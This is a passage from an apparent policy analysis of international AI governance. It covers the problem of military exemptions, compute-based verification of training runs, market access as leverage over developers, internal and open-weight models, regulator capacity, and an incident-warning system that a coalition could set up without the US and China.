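A government could keep its most dangerous models off any register by calling them military. Governments usually address this problem by excluding weapons and covering the rest, as they did with the convention on nuclear accidents. The United States and China have similarly agreed to handle crisis communications between their armed forces in a separate memorandum.

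Any agreement would probably need an exemption of this kind, but it is harder to police for AI than for reactors. The same model can write business software and plan a cyberattack, so a ministry could exempt an awkward civilian project by buying it. States may also break promises that nobody checks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran a very large weapons programme for years afterwards. An international body limited to civilian AI could still spread warnings, but it could not assure its members that no state was secretly building something dangerous.

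Civilian filings are hard to check too. Outsiders can see a large data centre in satellite images and estimate from its power supply how many chips it holds, but they cannot see what the chips are doing. A 300-megawatt centre with 200,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 operations in a year. A training run of 10^26 operations would use about 4% of that, or roughly two weeks of the centre's full capacity. An inspector who had accounted for 95% of the centre's work could therefore still have missed the training of a frontier model.

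Larger runs are harder to hide. A run of 10^27 operations would use about 40% of the same centre's annual computing capacity, and would show up in any honest accounting. Counting compute is therefore most useful for verifying the largest models, as long as the developer doesn't spread the work over many sites. It is much less useful for small models that learn from large ones, or for the extra computing that makes a finished model more capable.

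It is better to check from inside the developer, where an authority with legal powers can read logs, question staff and protect employees who report a false filing. A foreign counterpart could then rely on that authority's findings, much as one country's medicines agency may rely on another's inspection. This could work between the Netherlands and Canada, but it would be much harder between the United States and China, since each would suspect the other's officials of protecting their own companies. The two governments would need foreign inspectors on site or tamper-proof records made by the chips, and neither has offered either.

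Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Security Council to work out how to verify what models can do, which is a different task from finding undeclared models. An inspector with full access to a declared model might still underestimate what it can do. In the joint tests, for example, faults in the test environment made agents look less capable than they were.

### Whether market access can compel cooperation

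Countries without frontier developers can still decide which companies can sell to their citizens. Supporters of an international body see this power as their best answer to American and Chinese refusal. Companies could respond by moving elsewhere or keeping their products out of those markets.

Relocating frees a developer from fewer rules than it seems to. The EU's duties apply to models sold in the EU, so a developer that moves from Paris to San Francisco and keeps its European customers must still notify the Commission. A company can change its registered address quickly, but moving its researchers and finding a new power supply takes much longer. Relocation mainly weakens rules on training within a country. If Australia sets strict conditions for frontier training on its territory, a developer can train elsewhere and sell the finished model to Australians.

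Developers' threat to keep products out of a market is more credible. In 2023 OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and giving users more control over their data. In 2024 Meta withheld a new image-capable model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. OpenAI knew what Italy wanted and could do it at little cost, whereas Meta feared a legal risk it could not measure. Clear rules with modest costs are therefore more likely to keep developers in a market than vague or expensive ones.

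Some rough figures show how far the threat might reach. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, 20% of it from the EU and 2% from Australia. It would risk $6 billion a year by leaving the EU and $600 million by leaving Australia, so a $20 million filing and audit would be worth paying for in either market. But if a rule required the company to delay its next model everywhere, and it expected to lose a quarter of its worldwide revenue to a faster rival, the delay would cost $7.5 billion and the company would do better to leave the EU.

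These shares are assumptions, and a real company would also consider later years. Still, the comparison suggests that the threat of losing access to even a large market can persuade a company to share information and accept testing, but may not persuade it to show restraint. A coalition strengthens the threat by combining its members' markets. Australia alone has little to bargain with, but a company avoiding a rule shared by the EU, Canada, Singapore and Australia would have to give up all four markets.

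Governments could withhold other things besides the right to sell.

| What a government could withhold | EU and its member states | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell a frontier model | The Commission can already restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Planned, but the law and penalties do not yet exist |
| Government contracts | Yes, within the limits of trade agreements | Yes, within the same kind of limits |
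| Permission and power for data centres | Yes, mostly through national and local authorities | Yes, and the government proposed rules in September for centres of 30 megawatts or more |
| Machines that make advanced chips | The Netherlands controls exports by ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | No comparable product |

ASML's machines are by far the strongest lever on this list and the hardest to use. The Dutch government already bars exports of the most advanced ones to China. Extending the ban to the factories that make chips for American developers would damage Europe's own chip supply, and the machines already installed would keep working for some time. No government would take that step just because a developer had failed to file a form.

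Even an ordinary ban on sales hurts the country that imposes it. Hospitals, banks and software companies would lose, perhaps within days, a tool they depend on. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs, since the Commerce Department has made resisting foreign regulation of American technology part of CAISI's job. A threat to ban sales is most believable when customers have a good substitute. For many purposes, customers in Europe could turn to Mistral or to open models, but there may be no substitute for the most capable models.

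### Internal models and open weights

A company that uses a model only internally usually sells other models, and a government could make permission to sell those depend on disclosure of the internal one. The EU's law mostly places duties on particular models, and exempts some research before a model reaches the market. Australia's plan suits this purpose better because its six duties would apply to companies that want to operate in the country, and would include security during development. If Australia's parliament added a duty to list internal models, OpenAI could not refuse on the grounds that a model was not for sale there.

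The method would fail for laboratories that sell nothing abroad, either because a state owns them or because they plan to profit only from their own research. Outsiders also know least about these laboratories' models.

Open weights raise the opposite difficulty, since anyone can obtain the model and there may be no sale to block. A government can ask websites such as Hugging Face to stop hosting it, but copies would remain elsewhere. The Paris signatories acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards. They did not settle how to prevent this while preserving the benefits of open models for research, which they also wanted.

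An authority can do the most about an open model before its release. If the developer had to give a few weeks' notice, cyber security agencies in several countries could test the model and fix the security flaws it was likely to exploit. But a developer with no business in those countries would have little reason to cooperate. Most governments could therefore prepare for a Chinese or American open model only if the developer volunteered a warning or the authority in its home country shared one.

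### Too few people to read the files

Even the EU's AI Office had only about 40 people working on AI safety when its enforcement powers were about to take effect, and most of the countries that signed the September call have far fewer specialists. Moldova or Kenya could open a register quickly, but might struggle to tell a sound safety report from one with little substance. Developers may also resent answering twenty sets of technical questions from officials who cannot judge the replies.

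Small countries can avoid much of this by dividing the work. One authority could take the lead on each developer, as a home supervisor does for a bank, and send the others its conclusions. The group would have to assign developers to authorities so that no developer could pick the most lenient one. Smaller members would still need a few people who could question the lead authority's findings.

Some countries have begun, modestly, to pool expertise. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November that their AI bodies would share testing practice and knowledge of the risks of advanced systems. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations, and the work depends on available resources. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries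 in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight countries in that region signed the September call at its launch, so the region would be a natural place to try a shared team of testers.

Lack of capacity is also the obstacle that the United States might help overcome. Kratsios wants countries to understand the technology for themselves, and CAISI already works on testing methods with foreign institutes. American officials could train foreign testers without accepting any authority above their own.

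### What could start without the two largest powers

A group led by the EU, Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries could set up a warning system within about a year. Each member would name a contact point available at all hours and agree to pass on reports of incidents affecting another member. Members with the necessary laws could require developers that sell in their markets to report such incidents wherever the victim was. If such an arrangement had linked the EU and Australia in August 2026, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach to the EU, which would have had to tell Australia. The EU would first need to sign confidentiality arrangements with the other members and settle whether its incident rules cover attacks on victims outside the EU.

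The same group could test models already on sale and publish comparable results, and its members could accept one another's audits. It could also keep a shared index of the models that developers had reported to any member. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised in Paris to cooperate on several of these points, so the group would not need to threaten them at the start.

An international monitoring body could not count on getting access to American models before release. The White House could repeat its September request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold new models back from British testers. Companies based in the United States would find such a request hard to refuse, whatever they had signed in Paris.

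The group also could not inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing, discover an undeclared training run there, or shut down a model that its developer used only in its own country. Its members could agree not to allow training above some level of capability, but the agreement would not bind the countries where most of that training takes place. If a Chinese or American developer exceeded that level, the group could call an emergency meeting, but only if someone had informed it.
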